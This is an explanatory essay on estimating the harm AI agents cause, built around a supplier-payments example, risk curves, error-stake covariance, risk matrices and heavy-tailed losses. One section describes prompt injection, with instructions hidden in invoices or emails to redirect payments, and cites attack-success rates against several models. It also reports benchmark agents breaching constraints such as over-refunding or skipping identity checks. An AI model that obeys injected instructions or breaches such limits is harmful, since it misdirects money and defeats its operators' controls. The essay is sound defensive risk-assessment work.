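# When multiplying error rate by consequence misstates the harm an AI system can do

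## Multiplying error rate by cost, and what the product assumes

Organizations that hand work to an AI system usually want to know in advance how much harm its mistakes will do. A common way to estimate this is to multiply the error rate by the average consequence. The error rate is the share of the system's actions that are wrong over a stated set of tasks. The average consequence is the average loss from one error, in money, lives or some other stated unit. The result, here called the product, is an estimate of the loss per action. People use it to decide on delegation, which means letting the system act without a person approving each action.

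Multiplying error rate by cost is better than looking at the error rate alone. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two file-management agents (AI systems that carry out tasks through software tools) that each get 80% of their tasks right. The first agent makes errors such as misnaming a folder, which someone can fix in a few seconds. The second agent twice permanently deletes documents from a shared drive. Their error rates are identical, but the second agent's errors do far more harm, and assigning a cost to each error accounts for that difference.

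### The payments agent

Suppose a firm has an AI agent that pays its suppliers. The agent makes 1,000,000 payments a year, averaging $500. It gets 1 payment in 10,000 wrong, and the firm loses the payment each time. The firm's calculation is short:

1,000,000 payments × 1/10,000 = 100 errors a year

100 errors × $500 = $50,000 a year

That comes to 5 cents per payment. Having a clerk check every payment would cost far more, so by this calculation the firm should let the agent pay without supervision.

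The firm fails if it loses more than $1.2 million in a year, which is 24 times the $50,000. At $500 per error, the agent would have to get more than 2,400 payments wrong in a year to exceed that limit, so failure looks unlikely.

### Expected loss

The firm is trying to estimate its expected loss, which is the average loss over all outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If outcome i has probability p_i and causes loss d_i, the expected loss is the sum of p_i × d_i over all outcomes. A coin flip that costs $100 on tails has an expected loss of $50, although no single flip costs $50.

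For one payment there are two kinds of outcome. The payment is right and the loss is zero, or the payment is wrong and the loss is some positive amount. Hence:

expected loss per payment = P(error) × E[loss | error] + P(no error) × 0

Here E[loss | error] is the average loss among the payments that go wrong. The second term drops out, which leaves the error rate times the average loss per error. This identity is exact as long as the average is finite, whatever the sizes of the payments and whether errors come singly or in batches. It also holds for the total over a million payments, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the errors depend on one another.

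The multiplication is therefore correct, but the firm can put the wrong number into it. The identity requires the average amount of the payments that go wrong. The firm used $500, the average over all payments, presumably because that figure was in its accounts. If the payments that go wrong average $5,000, the expected loss is $500,000 a year, ten times the firm's estimate.

The firm can also misuse the answer. Even if the $50,000 is accurate, it is an average over many possible years, and the firm has to survive each year separately. The firm can't tell from that average whether some of those years include a loss above $1.2 million.

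Anyone who treats the $50,000 as a sufficient basis for delegation takes on five assumptions:

- Errors spread evenly over stakes, so that the agent is as likely to get a $50,000 payment wrong as a $50 one.
- The average cost of an error is stable, which it may not be if losses have a heavy tail, with very large losses common enough to make up much of the total.
- Errors are independent, so that one wrong payment does not make another more likely.
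- Losses are recoverable, so that the firm can make good a bad year and carry on.
- Testing can establish the error rate, so that 1 in 10,000 is a fact about the payments the agent will really make.

The $50,000 estimate can be wrong if the stakes are uneven, the average is unstable or the error rate is mismeasured. Even an exactly correct estimate can be a poor guide to whether the firm should delegate if errors come in batches or cause losses the firm cannot recover from.

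### Risk as a set of scenarios

Engineers argued over this use of a single number long before AI agents existed. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) drew many of their examples from nuclear power. They proposed that asking about the risk of a course of action means asking what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet (s_i, p_i, x_i) of a scenario, its probability and its damage. They define risk as the whole set of triplets.

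A three-line version for the payments agent might look like this. The figures are illustrative, and each line describes one kind of year.

| Scenario | Wrong payments | Loss | Probability | Probability of a loss this large or larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated slips only | 20 | $10,000 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| The agent uses outdated bank details for one group of suppliers until an audit | 400 | $200,000 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
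| A faulty update misdirects most of one day's payments | 2,500 | $1,250,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

To fill in the last column, Kaplan and Garrick sort the scenarios from the smallest damage to the largest and add up the probabilities from the bottom. The worst year has probability 0.02. A year at least as bad as the middle line has probability 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10, and every year is at least as bad as the top line. Plotting these cumulative probabilities against the losses gives a staircase that descends to the right. Kaplan and Garrick draw a smooth line through the steps because they regard each scenario as a category that covers many possible sizes of damage. This line is the risk curve, which shows the probability that the loss exceeds any given size.

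The averages in this table are the same as before. The expected number of wrong payments is 0.90 × 20 + 0.08 × 400 + 0.02 × 2,500, which is 100. At $500 each, the expected loss is still $50,000, and the error rate is still 1 in 10,000. But the firm now has a 1 in 50 chance of losing at least $1.2 million, and therefore failing, in any given year. If the years are independent, that is about an 18% chance of failing within ten years. The product can't reveal this risk, because it would be the same for an agent that makes close to 100 errors every year.

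Kaplan and Garrick called the phrase "probability times consequence" misleading and preferred "probability and consequence". With one scenario, multiplying equates an unlikely disaster with a likely nuisance. With several, it reduces the risk to the mean of the risk curve, whereas they held that the risk is the curve itself.

Kaplan and Garrick also saw that curves are harder to rank than numbers. Suppose a second agent has the same error rate as the agent in the table, but its errors are independent and its payments are all exactly $500. Its yearly count of errors has a standard deviation of about 10, so it loses more than $30,000 in practically every year and more than $100,000 in practically none. The agent in the table loses more than $30,000 only one year in ten, but when it does, it loses a great deal more. For a pair of designs like this, Kaplan and Garrick say that the risks clearly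 differ but neither is simply bigger. A firm can force a ranking by using a utility function, which assigns a degree of badness to each size of loss, and comparing the averages. They accepted that this was possible but warned that averaging throws away a great deal of information. They wondered whether it would be better to look at both sets of curves and ask what the safer design is worth.

That question involves the benefits of delegation, which the product leaves out. Kaplan and Garrick held that no risk is acceptable in isolation. In their view, a rational person accepts a risk only in return for some benefit, and refuses it if the same benefit is available at less risk. The firm therefore has to weigh the 2% chance of failure against what the agent saves and what a safer arrangement would cost.

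The 0.08 and 0.02 in the table are themselves uncertain, because no one has run the agent for enough years to measure them. Presenting them as single numbers overstates what the firm knows. Kaplan and Garrick's second, fuller definition of risk replaces each probability with a distribution over how often the scenario would occur in a very long series of repetitions. This produces a family of risk curves instead of one. A reviewer can then say, for example, with 90% confidence that losses of $1 million or more occur no more often than some stated frequency.

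The table may also omit some scenarios. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US assessment of accidents at nuclear plants, complained that the scenarios to worry about were the ones its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this criticism of the method and added a final category, "other", to the list of scenarios. Its probability is estimated from evidence, like that of any other category, and the evidence always includes the fact that nothing in the category has happened so far. That fact can be useful evidence after decades of experience with many similar plants, but it is very weak evidence for an agent that has been paying suppliers only since the spring.

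Kaplan (1997) later went further in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, arguing that only the complete set of triplets is always enough to describe risk, and that risk is not a number, a curve or a vector. He also recalled that the Society for Risk Analysis, when it was new, set up a committee to define "risk". The committee gave up after four years and advised each author to choose a definition and explain it.

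### Definitions in current use

Some engineers still define risk as the product. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an online engineering textbook, gives Kaplan and Garrick's set of scenarios as the more general definition but adopts the expected value as its primary one. There is a reasonable case for this, since the expected value is precise for a given set of scenarios and comes in a convenient unit such as euros per year. The textbook also acknowledges that a single value cannot show whether the risk comes from many small losses or from a few large and unlikely ones, and it recommends using the risk curve as well. Its disagreement with Kaplan and Garrick is therefore mostly about what to call "risk".

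The EU AI Act defines risk as the "combination" of the probability of a harm and its severity, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Multiplying is one way to combine two quantities, but the definition contains no formula, so a firm that multiplies error rate by cost cannot cite Article 3 as its authority for doing so. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the definition is unchanged in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the new text.

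*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) is one attempt to bring the scenario approach to AI. It starts from a method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to trace how accidents unfold and how likely each path is. Assessors work through the ways an AI system could cause harm and place each in a band of likelihood and a band of severity. They use bands, which may span an order of magnitude, because novel or rare events offer too little history for a precise probability. The tool combines the results into aggregate estimates, but it also documents the scenarios and assumptions behind them, so readers can see what produced the total.

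### The product in a test of AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues used the product of error rate and cost in an AI evaluation. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, with agents that can issue refunds and change bookings. The researchers kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

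They scored the agents on consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. By safety they mean something narrow, namely how bad the consequences are when an agent fails at a legitimate task. The formula is:

safety score = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

A violation is a breach of a listed constraint, such as refunding more than the customer paid or skipping an identity check. An AI judge, GPT-4o, reads the record of the agent's actions, looks for violations and rates the severity of errors from 0 to 10. Each rating maps to a weight of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium or 1 for high. If a task has several violations, the worst one sets the weight.

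They attribute this formula to Kaplan and Garrick as the classical formulation of risk, which is odd because Kaplan and Garrick reject that definition in their 1981 paper. Their objection to the product also applies to the score. Suppose one agent commits a low-severity violation (weight 0.25) in 4% of its tasks, and another commits a high-severity violation (weight 1) in 1%. The score subtracts 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01 for the first agent and 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 for the second, so both score 0.99.

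Rabanser and colleagues describe splitting risk into frequency and severity as "a mathematical identity, not a design choice". That is true of the multiplication, for the reason given earlier, but the severity weights are a design choice, and the score depends heavily on them. The judge's instructions describe ratings from 6 to 8 as high severity and give exposure of personal data as an example. The conversion to weights treats the same ratings as medium, so such an exposure enters the score at 0.5. The weights also cover a narrow range. The worst violation counts only four times as much as the mildest, although a lost payment of $50,000 costs the firm a hundred times as much as a lost payment of $500.

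The safety results were fairly encouraging. The newest frontier models had markedly lower violation rates, and most violations were of low to moderate severity. The most common violation on τ-bench was financial, an incorrect charge or refund, and the payments agent does similar work. The researchers add that even rare severe failures can do great harm. They acknowledge that two benchmarks cover a narrow slice of real work and that an AI judge has reliability problems of its own. They also point out that a failure rate in the classical engineering sense assumes a known distribution of demands on the system, which agents that may meet any web page, tool or instruction do not have. A violation rate on τ-bench therefore applies only to τ-bench's tasks, and applying it to a firm's supplier payments would require a separate argument.

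The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions. They call safety violations a "tail phenomenon" and say averaging would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. Instead, they treat any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint. Their reasoning is good, but it also applies to the safety score itself, which is already an average over tasks. The agent in their example would score 0.99 on safety alone. Expected shortfall, the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, would distinguish the two agents with equal scores, because average severity over the worst 1% of tasks is 0.25 for the first and 1 for the second.

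## Checking whether errors fall on the costliest decisions

The firm's $50,000 estimate is correct if the agent is as likely to get a large payment wrong as a small one. Suppose 900,000 of the firm's payments are for $100 and the other 100,000 are for $4,100. The average is still $500 and the agent still makes 100 errors a year, but the cost of those errors depends on which payments it gets wrong.

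| How the 100 errors fall | Errors on $100 payments | Errors on $4,100 payments | Loss in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on small payments | 100 | 0 | $10,000 |
| Evenly | 90 | 10 | $50,000 |
| Three times as often on large payments | 75 | 25 | $110,000 |
| All on large payments | 0 | 100 | $410,000 |

The error rate is 1 in 10,000 in every row, so the product is always $50,000. But the expected loss more than doubles if the agent's error rate on large payments is just three times its rate on small ones.

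### The covariance term

Let p be the probability that the agent gets a particular payment wrong, and let C be the loss if it does. Both differ from one payment to the next. The expected loss per payment is the average of p × C over all payments, and a standard identity splits that average in two:

E[pC] = E[p] × E[C] + Cov(p, C)

E[p] is the overall error rate and E[C] is the average stake, so the first term is the product the firm calculated. The second term is the covariance, the average of (p − E[p]) × (C − E[C]). It is positive if the agent tends to err more on expensive payments, negative if it tends to err more on cheap ones, and zero if error probability and stake are unrelated.

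In the last row of the table, p is 1 in 1,000 for a large payment and zero for a small one. A large payment contributes (0.001 − 0.0001) × ($4,100 − $500), or $3.24. A small payment contributes (0 − 0.0001) × ($100 − $500), or 4 cents. Large payments are a tenth of all payments, so the covariance is 0.1 × $3.24 + 0.9 × $0.04, which is 36 cents. Adding the firm's 5 cents gives 41 cents per payment, or $410,000 a year. When all the errors fall on small payments, the covariance is minus 4 cents and the expected loss is 1 cent per payment.

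A firm with good records of past errors can skip this calculation, because the average amount of the payments that went wrong already accounts for the covariance. But a firm still deciding whether to delegate has few such records.

Where the errors fall also changes how close the firm is to failing. If they all fall on large payments, 293 are enough to take it past its limit, instead of more than 2,400.

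### Costly cases can be harder

Large payments are often less routine than small ones. A $100 payment may be a fixed monthly subscription, while a $4,100 payment may go to a new supplier or settle a disputed invoice. An agent could easily make more errors on the unusual ones.

There is some indirect evidence that errors fall on the costliest decisions. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes current AI systems' abilities as "jagged". Leading systems do well on some difficult tasks but fail at simpler ones, such as counting the objects in an image or recovering from basic errors in longer workflows. Difficulty with longer workflows could affect large payments in particular, if the agent has to match a purchase order, a delivery note and a contract before it pays.

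However, this evidence is about kinds of task, not amounts of money. It gives the firm reason to expect error rates to vary between payments, but the rate could be higher on the small ones. For example, an agent might read a complicated contract correctly and then mistype the amount of a parking fee.

### An attacker chooses the case

Someone trying to steal from the firm will prefer the large payments. One method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or an invoice. If the attack works, the agent follows those instructions as if they had come from its user.

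AI developers now publish figures on how often this happens. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 report on how the company tested the model, includes several sets. One set comes from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. The benchmark uses attacks meant to make an agent do irreversible harm, including making unintended financial transactions.

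| Model | Attacker succeeds on one attempt | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

Fifteen attempts raise the attacker's chance of success by a factor of 6 to 11. Results may not be directly comparable between companies, because Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and tested the others through public services that may have had them. The attacker's chance of success rises with the number of attempts for all three models.

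For honest mistakes, the firm can treat the error rate as depending only on the agent and the payments it handles. Under attack, the rate also depends on how many attackers there are and how persistent they are. Suppose 500 attackers each make up to 15 attempts to redirect a large payment, and the 2.0% figure holds for the firm's agent. About 10 of them would succeed. The number of wrong payments would rise by 10%, from 100 to 110, but the expected loss would rise by 82%, from $50,000 to $91,000.

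A low success rate per attempt can also hide a few weak spots. In Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, it would have succeeded at least once in about 27. The successes were therefore concentrated in certain scenarios, and a real attacker who found one of those would keep using it.

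Anthropic describes these coding tests as deliberately permissive. The attacker could refine its methods against the test scenarios, whereas real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking, and each extra attempt makes detection more likely. These are good reasons to expect lower rates in practice, but an agent that reads incoming invoices gives outsiders an easy way to keep trying.

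Safeguards help a great deal in some settings. Additional checks on what the agent reads reduced the coding attacker's successes from 13 scenarios to 4. In a browser test, attackers succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios against Opus 5 with extended thinking and no safeguards, and in none once Anthropic turned on its strongest set of safeguards.

Newer models are also much harder to attack than those of early 2026. In the February system card for Claude Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat, a single attack on an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. The success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. In July, an attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 1 of 14 scenarios on a computer-use test, although the two tests may not be equally hard. Opus 5.5 did similarly or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation in its *System Card* (Anthropic,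 2026). A firm that relies on an attack rate from last winter may be too pessimistic about current models, but it still needs to know how many attempts that rate assumes.

### People delegate more as errors become rarer

A firm that sees few errors has a reason to check the AI system less and hand it more decisions. If it does, the original estimate is out of date, because the firm measured the error rate while supervising the system more closely.

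The best evidence on how people extend trust comes from coding. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, analyzed millions of interactions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and with its models through other companies' software. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* summarizes the main figures: users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

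Anthropic called this a "steady accumulation of trust", but trust may not explain all of it. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, and Anthropic noted that some users may be changing the settings to suit their preferences (reposted in The Greek Courier, 2026). People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who stop after 20.

According to jc-aiwiki, an online summary of the study, the rate at which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% at around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. That can be a sensible way to supervise code, which a programmer can often correct afterwards, but it would be less useful for payments if the money has gone by the time anyone steps in.

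Manual approval may also catch fewer errors than a firm expects. Resilient Cyber reports that users approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may well have deserved approval, so the figure isn't proof that users were careless. But with approval rates this high, a firm can't assume that having an approval step stops many errors.

Suppose the payments agent prepares 1 payment in 2,000 wrongly and a clerk catches four out of five of these mistakes, so the firm observes 1 wrong payment in 10,000. After a good year, the firm stops reviewing the large payments because they take the clerk longest. The agent is no worse than before, but uncaught errors on large payments rise from 10 to 50 a year, and their cost rises from $41,000 to $205,000. The 90 uncaught errors on small payments still cost $9,000, so the total is $214,000, more than four times the firm's estimate.

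Users are also delegating more work to AI agents. In a later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic reported that the share of software projects on GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. More use raises the total loss even if the loss per action stays the same. Neither analysis measured whether users also gave agents decisions with more serious consequences, so the shift towards higher stakes remains a plausible inference.

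### Risk matrices and negative correlation

Many organizations use a risk matrix instead of multiplying error rate by consequence. A risk matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other, and each cell carries a rating such as low, medium or high. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found that these grids can rank hazards worse than chance would.

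His argument concerns hazards whose frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so more damaging events tend to be rarer. A small example like his shows how the ranking fails. Suppose a matrix splits probability into two bands at 0.5 and loss into two bands at $500,000. A hazard rates high if it is above both cut-offs, medium if it is above only one, and low if it is below both.

| Probability in a year | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
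|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | $150,000 | Medium | $90,000 |
| 0.40 | $350,000 | Low | $140,000 |
| 0.15 | $600,000 | Medium | $90,000 |

The hazard with the lowest rating has the largest expected loss. In all three rows, the probability and the loss in millions of dollars add up to 0.75. Among hazards with that sum, every one rated medium has a smaller expected loss than every one rated low. Someone who used this matrix to decide which of two such hazards was worse would be wrong every time the ratings differed, while someone who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

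*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats a more practical case from Cox's paper, based on a US military standard. One piece of equipment spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating, so the 10-pound leak ranks as the worse hazard. But the small spills add up to 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week.

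Eight to Late (2009), a blog post that works through Cox's proofs, explains that a matrix can misrank hazards even when frequency and severity are unrelated, not only when they are negatively correlated. Cox accepted that matrices can be very useful when the two are positively correlated, but in a passage that Wolters Kluwer quotes, he adds that negative correlation "may be common in practice". That seems likely, since most organizations have many small mishaps and few disasters.

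Cox compares methods against each hazard's expected loss, which is its probability times its consequence. His criticism therefore applies to methods that assess likelihood and severity separately, without keeping each likelihood paired with its severity, and not to multiplication done one hazard at a time. Cox made a similar objection to a counter-terrorism formula that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence, because correlations among the three terms can reverse its rankings. The firm's calculation has the same defect because it multiplies one average over all payments by another.

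Experts still use severity and likelihood to assess AI. MIT's *Severity × Likelihood Scatterplot* uses expert ratings to plot 24 AI risks by expected severity and likelihood of significant harm. Plotting each risk as a point and showing how the ratings spread across five severity levels keeps information that a grid of colored cells would discard.

### Extra care can make the product too pessimistic

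In most of the examples so far, the product understates the expected loss. A defender of the product can reply that sensible organizations take more care when more is at stake. A clerk who doesn't check a $100 payment may read a $4,100 invoice twice. If that care makes errors rarer on larger payments, the covariance between error and consequence is negative, and the product overstates the expected loss.

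The arithmetic supports this reply. Suppose errors start out evenly spread, and a clerk then reviews only the large payments and catches 8 of the 10 errors among them. That leaves 90 errors on small payments and 2 on large ones, which cost $17,200 in total. Multiplying the 92 remaining errors by $500 would give $46,000. A firm that relied on that figure might reject a worthwhile agent or pay for more checking than it needs.

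There is some evidence of such care in current AI systems. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model is much less likely than its recent predecessors to take actions that are hard to reverse. tianpan.co's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in production*, a commentary whose figures match those of Anthropic's autonomy study, reports that 80% of agent actions had technical safeguards, 73% had some human involvement, and only 0.8% were irreversible.

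These figures make a negative covariance plausible but don't establish one. The first is a developer's claim about its own model's willingness to take drastic actions, not its accuracy on large payments. The others are averages over all actions, so a safeguard rate of 80% could mean that nearly every dangerous action has a safeguard, or that many dangerous actions are among the 20% without one.

A firm that finds a negative covariance should also find out what causes it. If the clerk's review keeps the loss down to $17,200, the firm can't use that figure to justify stopping the review.

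### Measuring error rates by stake band

The firm can settle the question by dividing its payments into bands by how much an error would cost and measuring the error rate in each band. To calculate its expected loss, it multiplies the number of payments in each band by the band's error rate and average loss per error, then adds the results.

A simple random sample is a poor way to check whether errors fall on large payments. Among 10,000 randomly chosen payments, about 1,000 would be large. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that none of those 1,000 would be wrong, so the firm would learn almost nothing about the payments that matter most. It does better to sample large payments more heavily and correct for the oversampling afterwards.

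Suppose the firm audits 50,000 payments from each band and finds 4 errors among the small ones and 15 among the large ones.

| Band | Errors in 50,000 audited | Payments a year | Expected errors a year | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 4 | 900,000 | 72 | $7,200 |
| $4,100 | 15 | 100,000 | 30 | $123,000 |
| Total | 19 | 1,000,000 | 102 | $130,200 |

The overall error rate is still close to 1 in 10,000, and multiplying it by consequence would give $51,000, less than half the expected loss. Fifteen errors is a small sample, but the 95% confidence interval for losses on the large payments alone is about $69,000 to $203,000 a year, so even its lower end is above $51,000.

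The firm can also express the result as a value-weighted error rate, the share of the money that goes wrong. Here that is $130,200 out of $500 million, or 2.6 in 10,000. Multiplying this rate by the average payment of $500 gives the correct 13 cents per payment, because the weighting already includes the covariance.

Real payments come in many sizes, and a band that is too wide can hide the same problem. If the top band runs from $1,000 to $500,000, the agent may handle the $2,000 payments well and the $400,000 ones badly. The firm should use narrower bands at the top, and check the very largest payments individually if there are few enough of them.

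The firm also needs to test attacks separately, because an audit of ordinary payments contains only the attacks that people happened to try that year. For each band, it should record how often an attack succeeds within a stated number of attempts, and estimate how many attackers and attempts to expect. Whenever it raises the agent's payment limit or removes a human check, it should repeat the audit to measure the errors that remain.

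## Estimating the average cost when a few losses make up most of the total

An audit by stake band still needs an average loss for each band. In the top band, a few enormous payments can determine that average, and the audit may not include any of them.

Averages are easy to estimate for some quantities and very hard for others. *Fat-Tailed Distributions* (Cooke, Nieboer and Misiewicz, 2011) contrasts human height with hurricane damage, which has a heavy tail. If the tallest person you have ever seen was 2 meters tall, you may someday meet someone taller, but not someone 4 meters tall. Until 2005, the costliest hurricane in US history was Andrew, at $41.5 billion in 2011 dollars. Katrina then set a new record of $91 billion.

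### The tail exponent

The tail exponent measures how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. For large x, the probability that a loss exceeds x is roughly proportional to x^(-a), where a is the exponent. If a is 2, losses ten times as large are 100 times rarer. If a is 1, they are 10 times rarer, and if a is 0.7, only about 5 times rarer. A smaller exponent therefore means a heavier tail. (Papers that fit the probability density instead quote a + 1.)

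If losses have no cap, their average is finite only when the exponent a is above 1. To see why, losses can be sorted into ranges of $1,000 to $10,000, $10,000 to $100,000, and so on, each ten times as costly as the one below it. When a is 1, losses in each range are also ten times rarer than in the one below, so every range adds the same amount to the average and the sum grows without limit. When a is below 1, each range adds more than the last. When a is above 1, the added amounts shrink fast enough for the sum to be finite.

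The simplest heavy-tailed distribution is the Pareto distribution, which has a minimum loss m and the same exponent throughout:

P(loss > x) = (m/x)^a for x above m

average loss = a × m / (a − 1), if a is above 1

Suppose the costs of the firm's 100 errors a year follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.1 and an average of $500, instead of each being $500. The minimum loss is then $500 × 0.1/1.1, or about $45. Half of all errors cost less than $85, and 93% cost less than $500. The expected loss is still $50,000 a year.

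### Why a clean record understates the average

The firm's total losses in a year will rarely be close to $50,000. In a Pareto distribution, the share of the average that comes from losses above x is (m/x)^(a − 1), here (45.45/x)^0.1. On average, one loss a year exceeds about $2,990, the value of x for which 100 × (45.45/x)^1.1 equals 1. Losses above that size account for 66% of the $50,000 average, so all the smaller losses together account for only 34%.

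| Size of a single loss | How often | Contribution to the expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| $45 to $2,990 | 99 a year | $17,100 |
| $2,990 to $1.2 million | About 1 a year | $14,800 |
| Over $1.2 million | Once in about 730 years | $18,100 |

A typical year has roughly $17,000 in ordinary losses and perhaps one larger loss of a few thousand dollars. Losses total less than about $22,000 in half of all years and less than $50,000 in about ten years out of eleven. A firm that estimated its average from one year's errors would most likely get around $220 per error, less than half the true figure, even with accurate records.

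More than a third of the expected loss comes from single errors big enough to make the firm fail, which happen about once in 730 years. No record the firm could keep would be long enough to include them reliably. Nassim Taleb describes this pattern in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), where he calculates that 92% of observations fall below the true average for the power law known as the "80/20 rule".

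### How slowly the average settles

More data reduces the error in the average, but very slowly. The largest of n losses is typically about m × n^(1/a), and that one loss moves the average by about m × n^(1/a)/n. For exponents a between 1 and 2, the error therefore shrinks in proportion to n^(-(1 − 1/a)). With an exponent of 1.2 this is n^(-1/6), so ten times the precision requires a million times the data.

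| Tail exponent | Error in the average shrinks as | Data needed for ten times the precision |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | n^(-1/2) | 100 times as much |
| 1.5 | n^(-1/3) | 1,000 times as much |
| 1.2 | n^(-1/6) | 1 million times as much |
| 1.1 | n^(-1/11) | 100 billion times as much |

If the firm ran the same agent for a hundred years and averaged all 10,000 errors, its estimate would most likely be about $320, still well below $500. For exponents between 1 and 2, the sample average does eventually converge, because the law of large numbers holds whenever the true average is finite, although Cooke and colleagues write that it never does. But it converges too slowly for a firm to wait for it.

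Estimating an average can take much more data than people expect, even when the distribution's exponent looks safe. Taleb's *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018) compares distributions by how much averaging narrows their spread. A one-sided Pareto distribution with an exponent of 3 needs 543 observations to get the same narrowing as 30 observations from a normal distribution. With an exponent of about 1.14, Taleb's figure for the 80/20 rule, it needs over a billion more observations than the normal distribution.

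### Losses from breaches and cyberattacks

The $500 average and the exponent of 1.1 are assumptions. Some of the better evidence on how digital losses are distributed comes from computer security, where people have collected records of breaches and insurance claims for years.

An early study, Maillart and Sornette's *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2010), examined 956 incidents, mostly in the United States, in which organizations lost control of personal data between 2000 and November 2008. The largest exposed more than 90 million identities at the retailer TJX. For breaches of more than about 70,000 identities, the exponent was 0.7, give or take 0.1. The number of incidents rose very steeply until mid-2006 and then leveled off, but the distribution of sizes barely changed. The distribution was also similar across businesses, universities, government agencies and medical institutions.

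With an exponent below 1, total losses grow faster than the number of incidents, because a longer record is more likely to include an extremely large one. Maillart and Sornette estimate that even at a constant rate of incidents, total losses grow roughly as time to the power 1.4, so doubling the period would multiply the total by about 2.6. Someone who plotted those totals might conclude that security was getting worse even though the underlying risk had not changed.

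For breaches of more than 70,000 identities, the stretched exponential, a more flexible family of curves, did not fit enough better than the power law to justify its extra flexibility. The power law did not fit smaller breaches, perhaps because they often go unreported.

Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, studied incidents that hit several organizations at once. They used a language model to find cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 that arose from a shared event. From over 5,000 claims, they identified more than 150 events with at least two victims each. Four of the events were already known to have cost about $1 billion or more.

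The researchers could not use insurance payouts to measure losses, because insurers pay nothing below the deductible or above the policy limit, and many of the claims were still open. Instead, they counted the organizations that filed claims over each event, giving more weight to claims from years with fewer claims in the data. All four billion-dollar events ranked in the top ten on this count, so it tracks cost to some extent. But the costliest, the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, ranked only third, and another ranked seventh.

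The tail exponent was 0.74. An event ten times as large was 5 to 7 times rarer. If cost rises in proportion to the number of victims, each tenfold step in size adds 1.4 to 2 times as much to the average cost as the step below it, and the average has no limit unless something caps the size of events.

Henderson and colleagues found that a power law was plausible for these data, but they could not rule out a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, or a power law that falls off faster at very large sizes. Both alternatives fitted slightly better, though the differences were far from statistically significant. The choice matters because both alternatives have finite averages. The researchers used the pure power law partly because they wanted a worst-case estimate.

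Their extrapolation gives an event costing $100 billion to $250 billion about once every 206 years. They consider this fairly reassuring, since natural disasters have cost more than $100 billion five times in the last 20 years. But the 206-year estimate is very uncertain. When they refitted the curve to 10,000 random resamples of the data, the estimates had a standard deviation of 621 years.

The estimate also depends on how victims are converted into dollars. The fitted curve predicts an event ten times the size of the MOVEit breach, the largest in the data, about every 28 years. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, a separate list of historical catastrophes contains nine such events in 28 years. If the benchmark is CrowdStrike's $1.7 billion instead, there has been only one since 2005, though most of the historical losses occurred before then.

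Both studies count identities or organizations, not money. Henderson and colleagues cite earlier work in which the cost per record falls as breaches get larger. If cost is proportional to the number of victims raised to the power g, the exponent for cost is the exponent for victims divided by g. With g at 0.7, an exponent of 0.74 for victims becomes 1.06 for money, just above the threshold of 1 for a finite average. The two studies give good reason to expect a heavy tail in digital losses, but they don't establish that the average dollar loss is infinite.

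### What loss data exist for AI errors

The evidence on AI errors is much weaker. Ideally, a firm would have a list of errors from systems like its own, with the cost of each error and the number of actions that went right. The main public collections record reported incidents and rate their severity instead of measuring their cost.

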